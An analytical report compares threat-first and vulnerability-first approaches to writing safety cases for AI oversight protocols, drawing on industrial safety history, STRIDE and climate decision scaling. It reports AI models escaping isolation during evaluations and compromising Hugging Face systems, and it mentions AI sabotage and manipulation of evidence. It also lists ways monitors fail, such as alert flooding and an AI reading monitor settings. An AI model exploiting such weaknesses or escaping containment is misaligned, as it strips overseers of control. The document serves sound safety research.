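# Vulnerability-first and threat-first assessment of AI oversight protocols

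## Safety cases, oversight protocols and the two places to start

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Operators of nuclear plants, railways and oil platforms have written them for decades. AI companies have begun to adopt the idea. OpenAI describes safety cases as an "aspirational north star" in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026).

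An oversight protocol is the set of monitors, reviews, limits and stop rules meant to prevent harm from an AI system even if it misbehaves. Anyone writing a safety case for such a protocol has to choose where to start. They can list strategies that a misbehaving AI might try, then check the protocol against each one (threat-first assessment), or they can list the conditions under which the protocol stops working and only later consider what might cause them (vulnerability-first assessment). Water and climate planners have argued over much the same choice for two decades.

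### What a safety case contains

Every safety case has a top claim, an argument for that claim, evidence for the argument, and a description of the setting in which all of it holds. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, sketch the four parts for an imaginary AI model that anyone with a free online account can use. The top claim is that the model does not pose unacceptable risk, and they put a number on "unacceptable": a probability of one in ten million per year, or higher, of causing an event that kills at least a thousand people. The argument is that the model could not cause serious harm even if it attempted to. The evidence is a stack of reports on capability tests, expert consultations and outside testers' attempts to find dangerous behaviour. The setting includes who has access and for how long the case stays good; once the model has improved by more than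 an agreed margin, the developer has to write a new one. (They offer this as an illustration of the form, and do not claim that it would be adequate for a real system.)

A safety case needs an argument, so test results alone are not enough, however many there are. Its top claim must be about an outcome, so "we tested it with the best available methods" does not qualify. The developer bears the burden of proof, so the reviewer presumes that the system is unsafe until the argument convinces them otherwise.

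In that sketch, oversight is a background detail. An AI assistant monitors how people use the model and flags suspected violations to a member of staff. In a safety case for an oversight protocol, oversight is the main subject. The top claim becomes something like "with this protocol in place, this AI system doing this job will not cause harm above a given level, even if it misbehaves". Since the claim has to hold even if the system misbehaves, the argument can't rely on the system behaving well.

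A protocol's monitors are automated checks, often AI models themselves, that read what the system does and score how suspicious it is. People review some of what the monitors flag. Limits restrict what the system can do, such as which files it can open or how much money it can spend. Stop rules determine when the work must halt. OpenAI describes similar layers in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026): sandboxes (environments where a model can act without reaching anything outside), safeguards that block actions, monitoring, and an incident response procedure. No layer has to be perfect, but the safety case has to show that together they are good enough.

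### Where the practice comes from

The early history of safety cases is mostly British, and most of it came after accidents. In 1957 a plutonium-producing reactor at Windscale caught fire. The fire led to the country's first Nuclear Installations Act and to a nuclear inspectorate, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *UK celebrates 40 years of regulation*. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the first formal safety cases to the nuclear industry in 1965. An act of that year requires a nuclear plant to have a licence to operate, and *Safety Cases* (Wilkinson, 2002) explains that an adequate safety case is one of the standard licence conditions.

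The chemical industry came next. In 1974 several tonnes of cyclohexane escaped from a plant at Flixborough and exploded, killing 28 people. The Seveso disaster in Italy followed two years later, then a European directive, and in 1984 British regulations that required manufacturers to report what dangerous substances they held, what major accidents could happen and what they were doing to prevent them. Offshore oil was still not covered when the Piper Alpha disaster killed 167 people in the North Sea on 6 July 1988. Lord Cullen's inquiry made 106 recommendations. The first, quoted in *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?* (Thompson and Taylor, 2018), was that the operator should have to submit a safety case for each of its installations. The regulations that followed took effect on 31 May 1993, according to Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE). The practice has since spread to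 cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings.

The principle is that whoever creates a risk should work out how to control it, so the operator writes the safety case and an independent regulator challenges it. Wilkinson, an offshore safety official, thinks most of the benefit comes from writing the case. One of his examples is a 1970s oil platform with an extra pipeline added later. While preparing the safety case, its operator noticed long stretches of pressure-relief pipework with no emergency shutdown valves, and spent some £6 million on modifications. Another operator moved its living quarters to a separate structure at the end of a 70-metre bridge, and chose that length based on the predicted consequences of a riser failure on the main complex. In Wilkinson's account, the engineers started from a part whose failure would be disastrous and didn't first need to know what would make it fail.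 This is close to what vulnerability-first assessment recommends, although in these cases nobody was trying to cause a failure.

Buhl and colleagues report that practitioners mostly consider safety cases effective, but that there is little empirical evidence either way. In one well-documented failure, an RAF Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006 when leaking fuel met a hot pipe, and all 14 people on board died. Its manufacturers had written a safety case, for several hundred thousand pounds, that described the aircraft as safe. Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry, complains in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017) that people writing military safety cases argued that a platform was safe when they should have examined why it might not be. He recommends renaming them "Risk Cases". Feakins and colleagues note that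 the Ministry of Defence, among others, reviewed and rejected risk cases. The forum post *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases?* raises the same worry about AI, that a researcher whose task is to build an argument for safety has an incentive to reason towards that answer.

When the Nimrod safety case was signed off, 40% of its risks were still open or poorly mitigated, including the fatal one. People had identified that risk but had not dealt with it. Neither starting point fixes that problem, so the accident doesn't prove that the safety case should have started from what could fail.

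### Threats, vulnerabilities, hazards and conditions

A threat model describes who or what could cause harm, with what abilities and by what route. A vulnerability is a weakness that exists whether or not anyone exploits it. Johnston (2010), in *Being Vulnerable to the Threat of Confusing Threats with Vulnerabilities*, gives an example from physical security in which the threat is that thieves might break in and steal equipment, and the vulnerability is that the lock on the door is easy to pick. Usage varies. Security course notes from Rutgers University also include accidents, equipment failures and natural events among threats, which is why the definition above covers "who or what" could cause harm.

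Safety engineers usually begin from hazards, but they define the word in more than one way. Feakins and colleagues take a hazard to be a potential source of harm. They add that what AI researchers call a threat model looks much like what safety engineers call a hazardous event, meaning an event that can cause harm. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), a guide to one method of hazard analysis, defines a hazard more strictly, as a state of the system, or a set of conditions, that will lead to a loss if the environment is bad enough. For example, "the aircraft comes too close to other objects on the ground" is a hazard, and "brake failure" is only a possible cause of it. Analysts using the method list the losses they want to avoid, then the hazards, and look for causes later, because naming particular causes early makes it easy to overlook less obvious ones. The stricter definition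 is more useful for comparing starting points because it separates the dangerous state from its causes.

A breaking condition is similar to a hazard in this sense, except that it can also be a state of the system's surroundings. It is any state of the system or its surroundings in which the protocol no longer meets its performance threshold, the level below which it counts as having failed. Leveson and Thomas discuss a nuclear plant whose radioactive release is carried to a city by the wind. The release is a hazard but the wind is not, because engineers can't control the wind. Someone looking for breaking conditions would list the wind too.

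Johnston's lock example shows how assessors can find the same failure from either starting point. An assessor who starts from threats lists a thief who wants the equipment, a spy who wants the files and a vandal who wants to smash things, then asks how each would get in. All three would use the back door, which has a bad lock. An assessor who starts from vulnerabilities tries the building's doors, finds the bad lock, and then asks who could exploit it, which leads to the same thief, spy and vandal. The remedy in both cases is a better lock.

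The two approaches don't always find the same weaknesses, though. Johnston points out that threats and vulnerabilities do not map one-to-one, since many adversaries can exploit one weakness and one adversary can choose among many. Leaving the vandal off the threat list does no harm if the list includes a thief who would use the same door. But if it omits the only intruder who would come over the roof, nobody checks the skylight. The colleague trying the doors can also miss things, because a former employee who kept a key can get through even the best lock in the building, and picking locks won't reveal that.

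Some vulnerabilities also go unnoticed until someone imagines an attack. Johnston's example is a public road that runs close to a facility. The road is only an attribute of the site until an assessor thinks of a truck bomb, or of an insider throwing goods over the fence to an accomplice in a parked car, and these attacks call for different countermeasures. Johnston thinks understanding vulnerabilities is more powerful than understanding threats, but concludes that good risk management needs both assessments and that each depends somewhat on the other.

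### Why deep uncertainty makes the order matter

The starting point matters less when a kind of failure has happened many times, because accident records show the failure whether or not an analyst thought of it, and indicate roughly how often to expect it. Deep uncertainty means that the parties do not know, or cannot agree on, the probabilities, the model or the value of outcomes. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, observes that the usual tools for bringing expert knowledge into policy depend on predictions, and that under deep uncertainty these can undermine trust and get in the way of good decisions.

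AI oversight looks like a case of this. There is no long accident record for estimating whether a misbehaving AI system meets the figure of one in ten million per year from the sketch above, and no agreed model of such a system for deriving it. The outcomes are also in dispute. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a flaw in an AI system's goals becomes a hazardous event only once it threatens billions of dollars of damage, and who gets to decide. They also consider it unclear which hazardous events a developer should identify. Testing fills only part of the gap. Joshua Clymer, a researcher quoted in the forum post on prioritizing safety cases, warns of problems too rare to appear in evaluations but common enough to occur in deployment.

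In this situation, nobody tests what is left off the list, and an accident may be the first evidence of the omission. This applies to both kinds of list. A list of adversary strategies can leave one out. A stress test runs a model of the system under a wide range of conditions, however unlikely, to see where the system fails, but it can vary only the conditions that somebody thought to include in the model.

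Reservoir planners have a similar problem, because they do not know how much rain will fall over the next 40 years. Taner, Ray and Brown (2015), in *Vulnerability-based evaluation of water supply design under climate change*, distinguish two approaches. Scenario-led planning starts with climate model projections and examines the outcomes they imply. Vulnerability-based planning starts with the water system and looks for designs that are less likely to fail across a wide range of plausible futures. Their study of a water supply project in Kenya uses both in sequence, under a framework called decision scaling. They tested six reservoir sizes, from 40 to 140 million cubic metres, against many simulated climates, and only then used projections to judge how likely those climates were. In AI oversight, the protocol corresponds to the reservoir and threat models correspond to the projections. No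 published study appears to apply decision scaling to AI oversight, so the case for using it there rests on analogy. The analogy has an obvious weakness, because an AI model, unlike a drought, could choose to act when the system is most vulnerable.

### The three positions

One position is that a safety case should put threats first, starting with adversary strategies and showing why the protocol would catch each one or limit the damage. This focuses the work on what an adversary might actually do, and a reviewer can see at once which strategies the case considers.

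An assessment can also start with the conditions under which the protocol fails. Suppose a protocol's human reviewers can read 200 alerts a day (a made-up number), and performance falls below the threshold when more arrive. The assessors put this limit on the first page before asking whether the extra alerts would come from a busy week, a software fault or an AI system that caused them on purpose.

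The combined order also starts with breaking conditions, but then adds an independently written list of threats. The list helps assessors judge which of the conditions an adversary could bring about, and it may add conditions that the stress test missed. Without the list, assessors who start with breaking conditions ask only what could cause the failures already found.

Much of the disagreement is about list completeness, the share of the real threats or hazards that a list contains. The case for starting from failure is much stronger if failure conditions are fewer and easier to list than strategies, but it isn't obvious that they are.

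A safety case for an oversight protocol also has to account for an opponent. Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, writes that safety assurance normally covers a system under specified operating conditions, and harm from its intended use rather than from adversarial use. An oversight protocol, however, exists for cases where the AI system does not behave as intended. Security engineers have always had to consider adversaries, but Feakins and colleagues note that safety cases and security cases developed as separate domains, so there is no settled practice to copy. A breaking condition that seldom arises by chance is still a concern if an opponent can find it and steer towards it.

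The last difference is practical. A stress test needs a model of the protocol that can be run many times and that includes monitors, tired reviewers and an AI system. It is far from clear that anyone can build one good enough to trust. Once the conditions under which the protocol fails are known, somebody also has to decide which of them matter. Taner and colleagues could use climate projections for that, but oversight safety cases have no equally developed source of likelihoods.

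## The case for starting from adversary strategies

The case for threat-first assessment rests partly on a practice shared by computer security engineers and AI developers. Security engineers have defended systems against attackers for decades, and their usual method, threat modelling, begins with what those attackers might do. AI developers now work in much the same order.

### Threat modelling in information security

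An analyst starts by drawing a diagram of the system that shows who uses it, which programs it runs, where data is stored and how data moves. The analyst also marks the trust boundaries, where data passes from a less trusted part of the system to a more trusted one, such as from a public web form to a company database. These boundaries matter because an attack from outside has to cross one.

Then the analyst lists what can go wrong. Someone who only looks at the drawing and tries to think like an attacker will probably list the attacks they read about most recently, so many analysts work through fixed categories. The best-known set is STRIDE, which Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg devised at Microsoft in 1999. The last column below applies STRIDE to an imaginary oversight protocol.

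| Category | What the attacker does | Example in an oversight protocol |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spoofing | Pretends to be someone else | An approval appears to come from a reviewer but doesn't |
| Tampering | Changes data or code | Someone alters the activity log |
| Repudiation | Acts in a way that nobody can later prove | The log doesn't show which AI agent took an action |
| Information disclosure | Reads what should be secret | The AI system sees the monitor's settings |
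| Denial of service | Makes something unavailable | Reviewers get more alerts than they can read |
| Elevation of privilege | Gains powers it shouldn't have | The AI system opens files outside its limits |

The analyst goes through the drawing part by part and notes which of the six categories apply. All six can apply to a running program, but only tampering, information disclosure and denial of service apply to data in transit. Even a small system yields dozens of entries, so the team ranks them, usually by how much damage each would do and how likely someone is to carry it out. For each entry near the top, the team removes the feature that makes it possible, adds a safeguard, passes the risk to someone else or accepts it. The team then tests the safeguards, confirms that the drawing still matches the system, and repeats the exercise when the system changes.

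STRIDE is a little less threat-first than it looks, because its categories describe what happens to the system. An analyst can write down "reviewers get more alerts than they can read" without deciding who would cause it, and someone looking for conditions that break the protocol would write down the same thing. But the analyst using STRIDE finds the problem by imagining an attacker, and ranks it by how hard the attack is and what it would achieve.

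### The same order in developers' frameworks

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets California's AI transparency law and the European Union's Code of Practice. When OpenAI (2026) published it in May, the company said that its older Preparedness Framework remains the foundation for managing the most serious risks. OpenAI starts from four risk domains: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It focuses on severe harms, such as a single incident that kills more than 50 people or does $1 billion of damage. It develops threat models and risk scenarios for how such harms could occur, sets tiers of capability, runs evaluations to test the threats it has identified, and adds safeguards in proportion to the risk. If the remaining risk is still too high, it does not deploy the model.

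Among OpenAI's risk domains, loss of control is the closest to oversight. At Tier 1, a model deceives people only in narrow, heavily prompted situations. At Tier 2, it does long tasks about as well as a human expert and can reliably evade detection across a variety of evaluation methods. At Tier 3, monitoring can no longer reliably detect or rule out evasion of human control. OpenAI therefore defines its top tier partly by the failure of oversight, which is effectively a breaking condition. It calls most of these tiers exploratory and expects they may change substantially.

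Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, pairs four capability thresholds with safeguards. Two thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons, and one concerns automated research. The fourth covers AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. In the near term, Anthropic has in mind systems used inside AI companies, where they could influence how their successors are trained. It recommends that a developer at this threshold make a strong argument that its systems will not carry out such sabotage. The evidence might include limits on access, code review, monitoring, and tests of the systems' capabilities and inclinations.

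Anthropic also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, and its prescribed contents follow the same order. The company explains how it chose which threat models to assess, specifies them, presents evidence about each AI model, and describes the safeguards. It then assesses the remaining risk threat by threat before judging the overall level. According to the forum post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one hope behind such policies was that they would increase efforts to tie capabilities to threat models.

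Companies can sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI as a way to comply with the AI Act. Developers who sign its *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) must identify the systemic risks that their model could pose, meaning severe risks on a large scale. For each risk, they must develop scenarios of how it could happen, in suitable number and detail. They base their risk modelling on these scenarios and use it, along with evaluations, to decide whether the risk is acceptable. The Code names four risks that every signatory must consider, the same four domains that OpenAI uses. METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a template from an organisation that evaluates AI models, also has developers identify risks, analyse them and then decide whether to accept them.

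These documents show that developers and regulators start from threats, but they are weaker evidence that this approach works for an oversight protocol. A capability threshold mostly determines when a developer needs safeguards, whereas a safety case for a protocol has to establish whether the safeguards are good enough.

### How the first AI safety cases put threats in order

*Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) proposes building a safety case in six steps. First, the developer defines everything it wants to deploy, including the people and ordinary software around the AI models. Second, it replaces the vague claim that the system "won't cause a catastrophe" with specific outcomes to rule out, such as a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) leaving the server. Third, it justifies its assumptions about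 the setting, for instance that outsiders can't steal the weights. Fourth, it divides the system into subsystems. Fifth, it looks for ways that each subsystem could cause an unacceptable outcome on its own. Sixth, it considers what the subsystems could do together.

Clymer and colleagues call the unacceptable outcomes threat models, although by the strict definition in the *STPA Handbook* these outcomes are closer to hazards. They also model their steps on failure modes and effects analysis, a traditional method in which an engineer works out how each component could fail. They consider adversary strategies later, when arguing that each subsystem is safe.

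A developer can argue that its AI systems are unable to cause a catastrophe, that control measures would stop them, that they are trustworthy, or that credible AI advisers have vouched for them. The second of these, the control argument, is the one that fits an oversight protocol. It conservatively assumes that some AI systems and users will pursue their best available strategy for causing a catastrophe. A red team, playing the attacker, tries to list those strategies and show that none would succeed against the control measures. To test a strategy, the red team designs a proxy task, meant to be something the AI system would have to be able to do to carry out the strategy. If the system fails the task even after developers have trained it to succeed, that is evidence that it couldn't carry out the strategy.

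Buhl and colleagues work downwards from the objective to capability limits and then to evaluations. A developer can take the limits from its existing safety framework, but they insist that it must also explain why a system below those limits poses acceptable risk. They expected early safety cases to argue mostly that AI systems were not capable enough to do serious harm.

For some risks, developers can no longer argue that a model is safe because it lacks dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, concluded that Astra meets the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the first of the company's models to do so. Given suitable tools, Astra can find previously unknown flaws and work out how to exploit them in a wide range of well-defended systems, without human direction. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model at a Critical threshold needs safeguards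 during development, even if the company doesn't plan to release it. An argument for Astra's safety has to depend on those safeguards and on what Astra or its users might try against them.

Researchers have revised the 2024 proposals more than replaced them. Feakins and colleagues note that the UK AI Security Institute based its safety case templates on Clymer's categories, and they object that this line of work focuses on deployment. They argue that an aircraft engine is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and that testing it against bird strikes is only one step. They want developers to identify hazards from the start and track them until the system is retired. In their worked example, however, the top claim still depends on a short list of hazardous events: weapons capabilities, and deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers'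 aims.

OpenAI moved in the same direction in September 2026, when it called for structured safety documentation before any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for good results, continues. According to Bu Shuqing (2026), in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, the documentation covers training, containment and monitoring. The monitors have to catch a high share of known types of misbehaviour, so this requirement also starts from a list of threats. A member of another team, who is not limited to that list, looks for holes in the safety case and writes a dissenting report.

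### Why begin with an opponent

If a developer reports that its monitor catches, say, 95% of harmful actions, the figure means little without a description of those actions, because the monitor might catch nearly every clumsy attempt and miss most of the careful ones. A list of adversary strategies supplies the test cases, and assuming that the opponent uses the best of them makes the result cautious. A stress test can show how many alerts it takes before reviewers fall behind, but it can't show whether they would recognise a harmful action unless somebody has first described some. Probably the strongest argument for starting with threats is that many of the conditions under which a protocol breaks can't be written down without an opponent in mind.

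Threat models also help assessors decide what to leave alone. OpenAI builds its weapons safeguards mainly against biological and chemical threats. People trying to build a nuclear weapon would still need classified expertise, fissile material and specialised equipment, whatever a model told them. An assessor who looked only for weaknesses could find plenty of nuclear physics in a model's answers and have no way of telling that it matters less than the biology. Anthropic uses threat models to decide how much protection is enough. For AI systems that could help to create new biological weapons, it describes the attacker as a well-resourced team, such as one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes. It bases the recommended level of security on the strongest plausible attackers not bound by a credible safety regime.

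It is hard to know when to stop listing vulnerabilities without an adversary in mind. Reviewers could fall ill, the log could fill up, the monitor could encounter a language it handles poorly, and a clock could drift. Any of these could break a protocol, but a list of them doesn't show which to fix first. In its first Risk Report under the current policy, in February 2026, Anthropic deliberately focused on a small number of particularly salient catastrophic risks. The argument is weaker against a careful vulnerability-first assessor, who also ranks failures but does so later. It is strongest where nobody has a good way to estimate how likely each failure is, which currently seems to be the case in AI oversight.

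Developers can update a list of threats when something goes wrong. During internal cybersecurity evaluations at OpenAI, with safeguards reduced for the test, AI models got past the controls meant to isolate them. They compromised some of the company's research infrastructure and systems belonging to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes applying the lessons of such incidents to alignment, monitoring, security and incident response. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that by August 2026 the company was already rewriting the Preparedness Framework and had new monitoring with a computing overhead of about 20%.

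Incidents can add to a list of breaking conditions as well as to a list of adversary strategies, but strategies are easier for other companies to reuse, which gives the threat-first approach a partial advantage. The number of alerts that overwhelms one company's reviewers is of little use to a company with different reviewers, but a description of what an AI system tried to do is useful to both. The drawback is that an incident has to happen before anyone can learn from it.

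Lists are also useful to regulators. An inspector can take the four risks named in the Code, look for the scenarios under each, check which evaluation and safeguard go with them, and then compare the results with another company's. Anthropic plans to have outside reviewers comment publicly on whether its Risk Reports contain enough information and where they disagree with the reasoning, though it has committed to a full external review only when a report covers highly capable models and has significant redactions. GovAI, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, welcomes the reports as a gain in transparency but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting. A list makes it easier to check that a developer has dealt with each threat it named, but it is little help in finding threats the developer didn't name, which takes an inspector who knows the system well.

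### What the view concedes

People who start from threats mostly accept that their lists are incomplete. Clymer and colleagues say that a red team is unlikely to consider every strategy for causing an unacceptable outcome. They therefore ask only that the red team be sufficiently competitive with real adversaries at finding strategies. Anthropic, for example, aims for its internal red team to be better at finding potential jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to ignore its restrictions) than all the participants in its established bug bounty programmes combined. A company can more or less measure this when the attackers are human. It is harder to see how a red team could show that it matches an AI system that may be more capable than its members and may adapt to what they do.

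Buhl and colleagues also concede that it is virtually impossible to assess every risk scenario individually, because people use frontier AI systems for almost anything. They suggest that developers may have to write safety cases for narrower uses. Risk scenarios are easier to assess for an oversight protocol that covers one AI system doing one job than for a model on general release.

The evidence may also be less solid than the list. OpenAI treats the result of a one-time test as a lower bound on what a model can do, since better tools or prompting may bring out more. It has also treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule that out. Anthropic says that at its highest threshold, AI systems might do much of the research behind the risk assessment. It wants developers at that point to consider carefully whether those systems have manipulated the evidence.

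OpenAI also records the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which its justification for accepting a risk may no longer hold. It writes this short list at the end of the process, after deciding that the risk is acceptable.

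## How decision scaling finds the climates in which a water system fails

Taner and colleagues assessed the Kenyan reservoir using decision scaling, in which planners first find the climates that would make a water system fail, then consult projections. *Decision scaling* (Brown, Ghile and colleagues, 2012) sets out the method and illustrates it with an example modelled on Boston's reservoirs.

Most water planners had been working in the other order. They began with general circulation models (GCMs), which simulate the global climate on a coarse grid. They chose a few projections, converted the output into local weather, used a hydrologic model to turn the weather into river flows, and fed the flows into a model of the reservoirs. This showed them how the system would perform in those few futures. If the system needed no changes under one projection and very expensive works under another,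 they had no good way to choose. They also couldn't tell whether other projections would have given a different answer.

### Why the projections come last

Even taken together, the projections may not cover everything that could happen. Brown and colleagues adopt the claim, from earlier work by the climate researcher David Stainforth and others, that a set of climate projections gives only a lower bound on the range of uncertainty. Suppose twenty models project between 1 and 3 degrees of warming (made-up numbers). The uncertainty is at least that wide, because a serious model produced each of those results, but nobody can tell from the twenty models how much wider it is.

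*Confronting Climate Uncertainty in Water Resources Planning and Project Design* (Ray and Brown, 2015), a World Bank guide for planning water projects, gives reasons to expect a wider range of future climates than global climate models project. The models have similar resolution and simplify the same physical processes, so they share any error in the underlying science. The range of results also grew between two generations of coordinated projections, which means the older set understated the uncertainty. The models also do worst on local floods and droughts, which matter most to reservoir designers.

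A planner who searches for failures only in the projected climates will therefore miss a failure that lies just outside them. Brown and colleagues search for failures without the projections, then use the projections only to judge which of those failures deserve the most concern.

### From a threshold to a map of failures

Analysts start by talking to the people who run the water system and the people who depend on it. They ask what weather has caused trouble in the past, and how badly the system would have to perform before something had to change. The answer to the second question becomes the performance threshold. It might be a minimum level of reliability or, for a proposed project, benefits that at least equal the costs. In a study of the Great Lakes, different groups of users had their own limits on acceptable water levels, and only some of those limits came from estimates of economic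 damage. The analysts then build a model that takes climate as its input and calculates the system's performance. (They can use published summaries of climate projections to guide these early discussions, so forecasts aren't completely absent from the first step.)

Next, the analysts run the model over every climate that is even remotely plausible, and for now they ignore how likely each one is. They can change temperature and rainfall in regular steps, or they can generate tens of thousands of years of artificial weather. Either way, they pair climate statistics for a period of at least 30 years with the system's performance over the same period. They look for a small set of statistics, v, that explains most of the variation in performance, Y. Where they find one, they can fit a climate response function:

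Y = g(v)

The function lets analysts estimate, for example, the system's reliability under a given change in average temperature and rainfall without rerunning the hydrologic and reservoir models. It loses some accuracy, but Brown and colleagues expect the loss to be small compared with the uncertainty about the climate. If the function fits poorly, either climate has little influence on performance or its influence is hard to summarise, as it may be for short floods in small basins, where local weather dominates. The analysts learn this before they spend much money on climate research.

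The threshold divides the climates into two regions. In one, the system performs acceptably. The other is the failing region, the set of all tested conditions in which performance falls below the threshold. (If planners are comparing several designs, they can instead divide the climates according to which design does best.)

The analysts bring in the projections only at this point, placing each one on the map to see which region it falls in. They then have to judge only whether a climate in the failing region is more or less likely than one outside it. This is easier than predicting the future climate and needs less detail from the GCMs, so the analysts can stick to the averages over large areas and long periods that the models handle best. Even if the projections disagree on whether the future will be wetter or drier, they favour the same decision as long as they all fall on the same side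 of the line.

### Binary loss, and why the probabilities are weights

Decision analysts usually compare options by their expected loss. For a decision d and a set of possible climates c₁, c₂ and so on, they multiply the loss in each climate by the probability of that climate, and add up the results:

expected loss = Σ L(d, cᵢ) × Pr(cᵢ)

Brown and colleagues replace the loss L with a binary one. If Y* is the performance threshold, then

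loss = 1 if Y < Y*, and 0 if Y ≥ Y*

Every acceptable climate now adds zero to the sum, and every failing climate adds its own probability, so the expected loss is the probability of the failing region. Suppose there are only three possible climates, with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the system fails only in the last. Its expected loss is 0 × 0.7 + 0 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.1, or 0.1.

This saves planners from putting a price on a water shortage, but it treats a system that just misses its threshold the same as one that runs dry. Brown and colleagues allow for a continuous loss function where planners want to account for severity.

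Pr(cᵢ) is hard to estimate. Ideally, analysts would use Bayes' theorem, by which the probability of a climate, given what the models project, is proportional to its prior probability times the probability that the models would make that projection if that climate were coming. To estimate this last probability, analysts need a record of how earlier projections compared with what happened. Weather forecasters have such a record because they can compare yesterday's forecast with today's weather. But nobody can yet check a projection for 2075, and greenhouse gases have not noticeably changed the climate for long enough to test the models well against the past.

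Brown and colleagues treat each projection as equally likely, so the probability of the failing region is roughly the share of projections that fall inside it. They call the result a subjective probability, or a weighting of the risks found by the stress test, and say that the true probability is unknowable. The equal weighting is open to question because GCMs are not always independent of one another, as Maendly and Schwarz, two planners at California's Department of Water Resources, point out in their talk *Why Decision Scaling* (2025). Five projections that agree may therefore be closer to one piece of evidence than to five.

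Because planners apply the weights last, they can change them without repeating the stress test. Two people who disagree about the future climate can use the same map of the system's failures to see whether their disagreement affects the decision, and they don't need to settle it if it doesn't.

### The Boston-area reservoirs

The example is a simplified version of the Quabbin and Wachusett reservoirs, which supply Boston. Brown and colleagues set the threshold at 95% reliability, an arbitrary figure that they consider typical of water planning. In a real study, they would get it from the people involved. They assume a demand of 300 million gallons a day, the amount the reservoirs can dependably supply. Actual demand had fallen well below that because of conservation, so the results aren't a forecast for Boston.

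They generated 50,000 years of artificial monthly inflows, net of evaporation, and cut them into 1,000 segments of 50 years, each with its own average conditions. For each segment they calculated the reliability, meaning how often the reservoirs delivered the full amount. They also calculated the annual and monthly mean inflows, higher-order statistics, and how closely inflows resembled earlier ones. The annual mean inflow alone explained 98% of the variance in reliability.

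Such a simple result is plausible for reservoirs this large. Their usable storage is 255 billion gallons, about 850 days' supply at 300 million gallons a day, so a run of dry years matters much more than one dry summer followed by a wet winter. The 98% figure also makes the rest of the exercise much easier, because the analysts only need to know how climate affects one number.

The study used existing regression equations for the northeastern United States to estimate annual streamflow from drainage area, precipitation and temperature. The resulting climate response function gives the system's reliability for a given change in average temperature and average precipitation. Reliability barely changes over a large part of the map of these climate changes, but it drops quickly in the corner where temperature rises a lot and precipitation rises only a little. Warming makes more water evaporate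 from soil and plants before it can reach the rivers, and a small increase in rain doesn't make up for the loss. The failing region is the part of that corner where reliability is below 95%.

Brown and colleagues then laid 39 projections over the map, all for the same emissions scenario. They averaged each one over four periods: 2000–2025, 2025–2050, 2050–2075 and 2075–2100. In every period the median reliability was well above the threshold. A few projections fell below it, one of them a long way below. The estimated probability of the failing region was less than 15%, and in all four periods the weights favoured taking no action by a wide margin. (With 39 equally weighted projections, 15% is just under six of them.)

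The most extreme climates in the projections were not the most damaging. Planners who want to cover the uncertainty without running every projection often plot the projections by temperature and precipitation and pick the outermost points. In this example, reliability stayed above the threshold in the projections with the most warming, presumably because they also came with more rain. The projections that brought reliability close to the threshold or below it combined moderately high warming with little change in precipitation. A planner who took the hottest future as the worst case would have wrongly concluded that the reservoirs could cope with anything milder.

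Assessors of an oversight protocol may similarly be picking an outermost point when they test it against the most sophisticated strategy they can think of. A less sophisticated strategy that coincides with a backlog of alerts might do more harm, and they would only know that if they had worked out how the protocol responds to a backlog.

Brown and colleagues built the map with the year-to-year variability of inflows, and the tendency of dry years to follow one another, held at their historical values. If droughts began to last longer, reliability would fall even if the averages stayed the same, and the map wouldn't show it. They treat this as a residual risk, one that remains after planners have made their decision. Planners who decide to do nothing should still consider how they would handle a drought lasting several years, and should watch for signs that the one very bad projection is becoming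 more likely. The example also uses only one measure of performance, and Brown and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't demonstrate the method on a large, complex system.

### The World Bank and CRIDA procedures

Ray and Brown turned decision scaling into a four-phase procedure, called a decision tree, for World Bank water projects. In the first phase, a project manager fills in a worksheet to determine whether the project is sensitive to climate. If it is, analysts use a simplified model to quickly compare the effects of climate with those of other pressures, such as population growth. They carry out a full stress test only if climate is a dominant factor. In the last phase, planners manage the risks. If they can't make the project robust, they adjust it and repeat the stress test, or start again with a new design.

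The quick study is meant partly to save money, but it also affects what the stress test can find. Ray and Brown cite research on Amman, Jordan, in which projected population change had a greater effect on the future water balance than projected climate change did. A stress test of Amman's water supply that varied only the weather would have missed the larger effect. In a river basin in the southeastern United States, by contrast, changes in precipitation were the most significant risk. When a stress test varies several conditions at once, the failing region is hard to see on a chart, so Ray and Brown suggest scenario discovery, a statistical search for simple descriptions of the conditions in which a plan fails.

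UNESCO published a guide to a related procedure, Climate Risk Informed Decision Analysis (CRIDA), in 2018. Maendly and Schwarz adapt a chart from the guide that plots a system's performance against increasing stress, such as rising temperature. Without adaptation measures, performance drops early. With one measure the system copes with more stress, and with two or three, more still. Projections for 2030, 2050 and 2070 lie along the stress axis, so planners can see roughly when they would need each measure.

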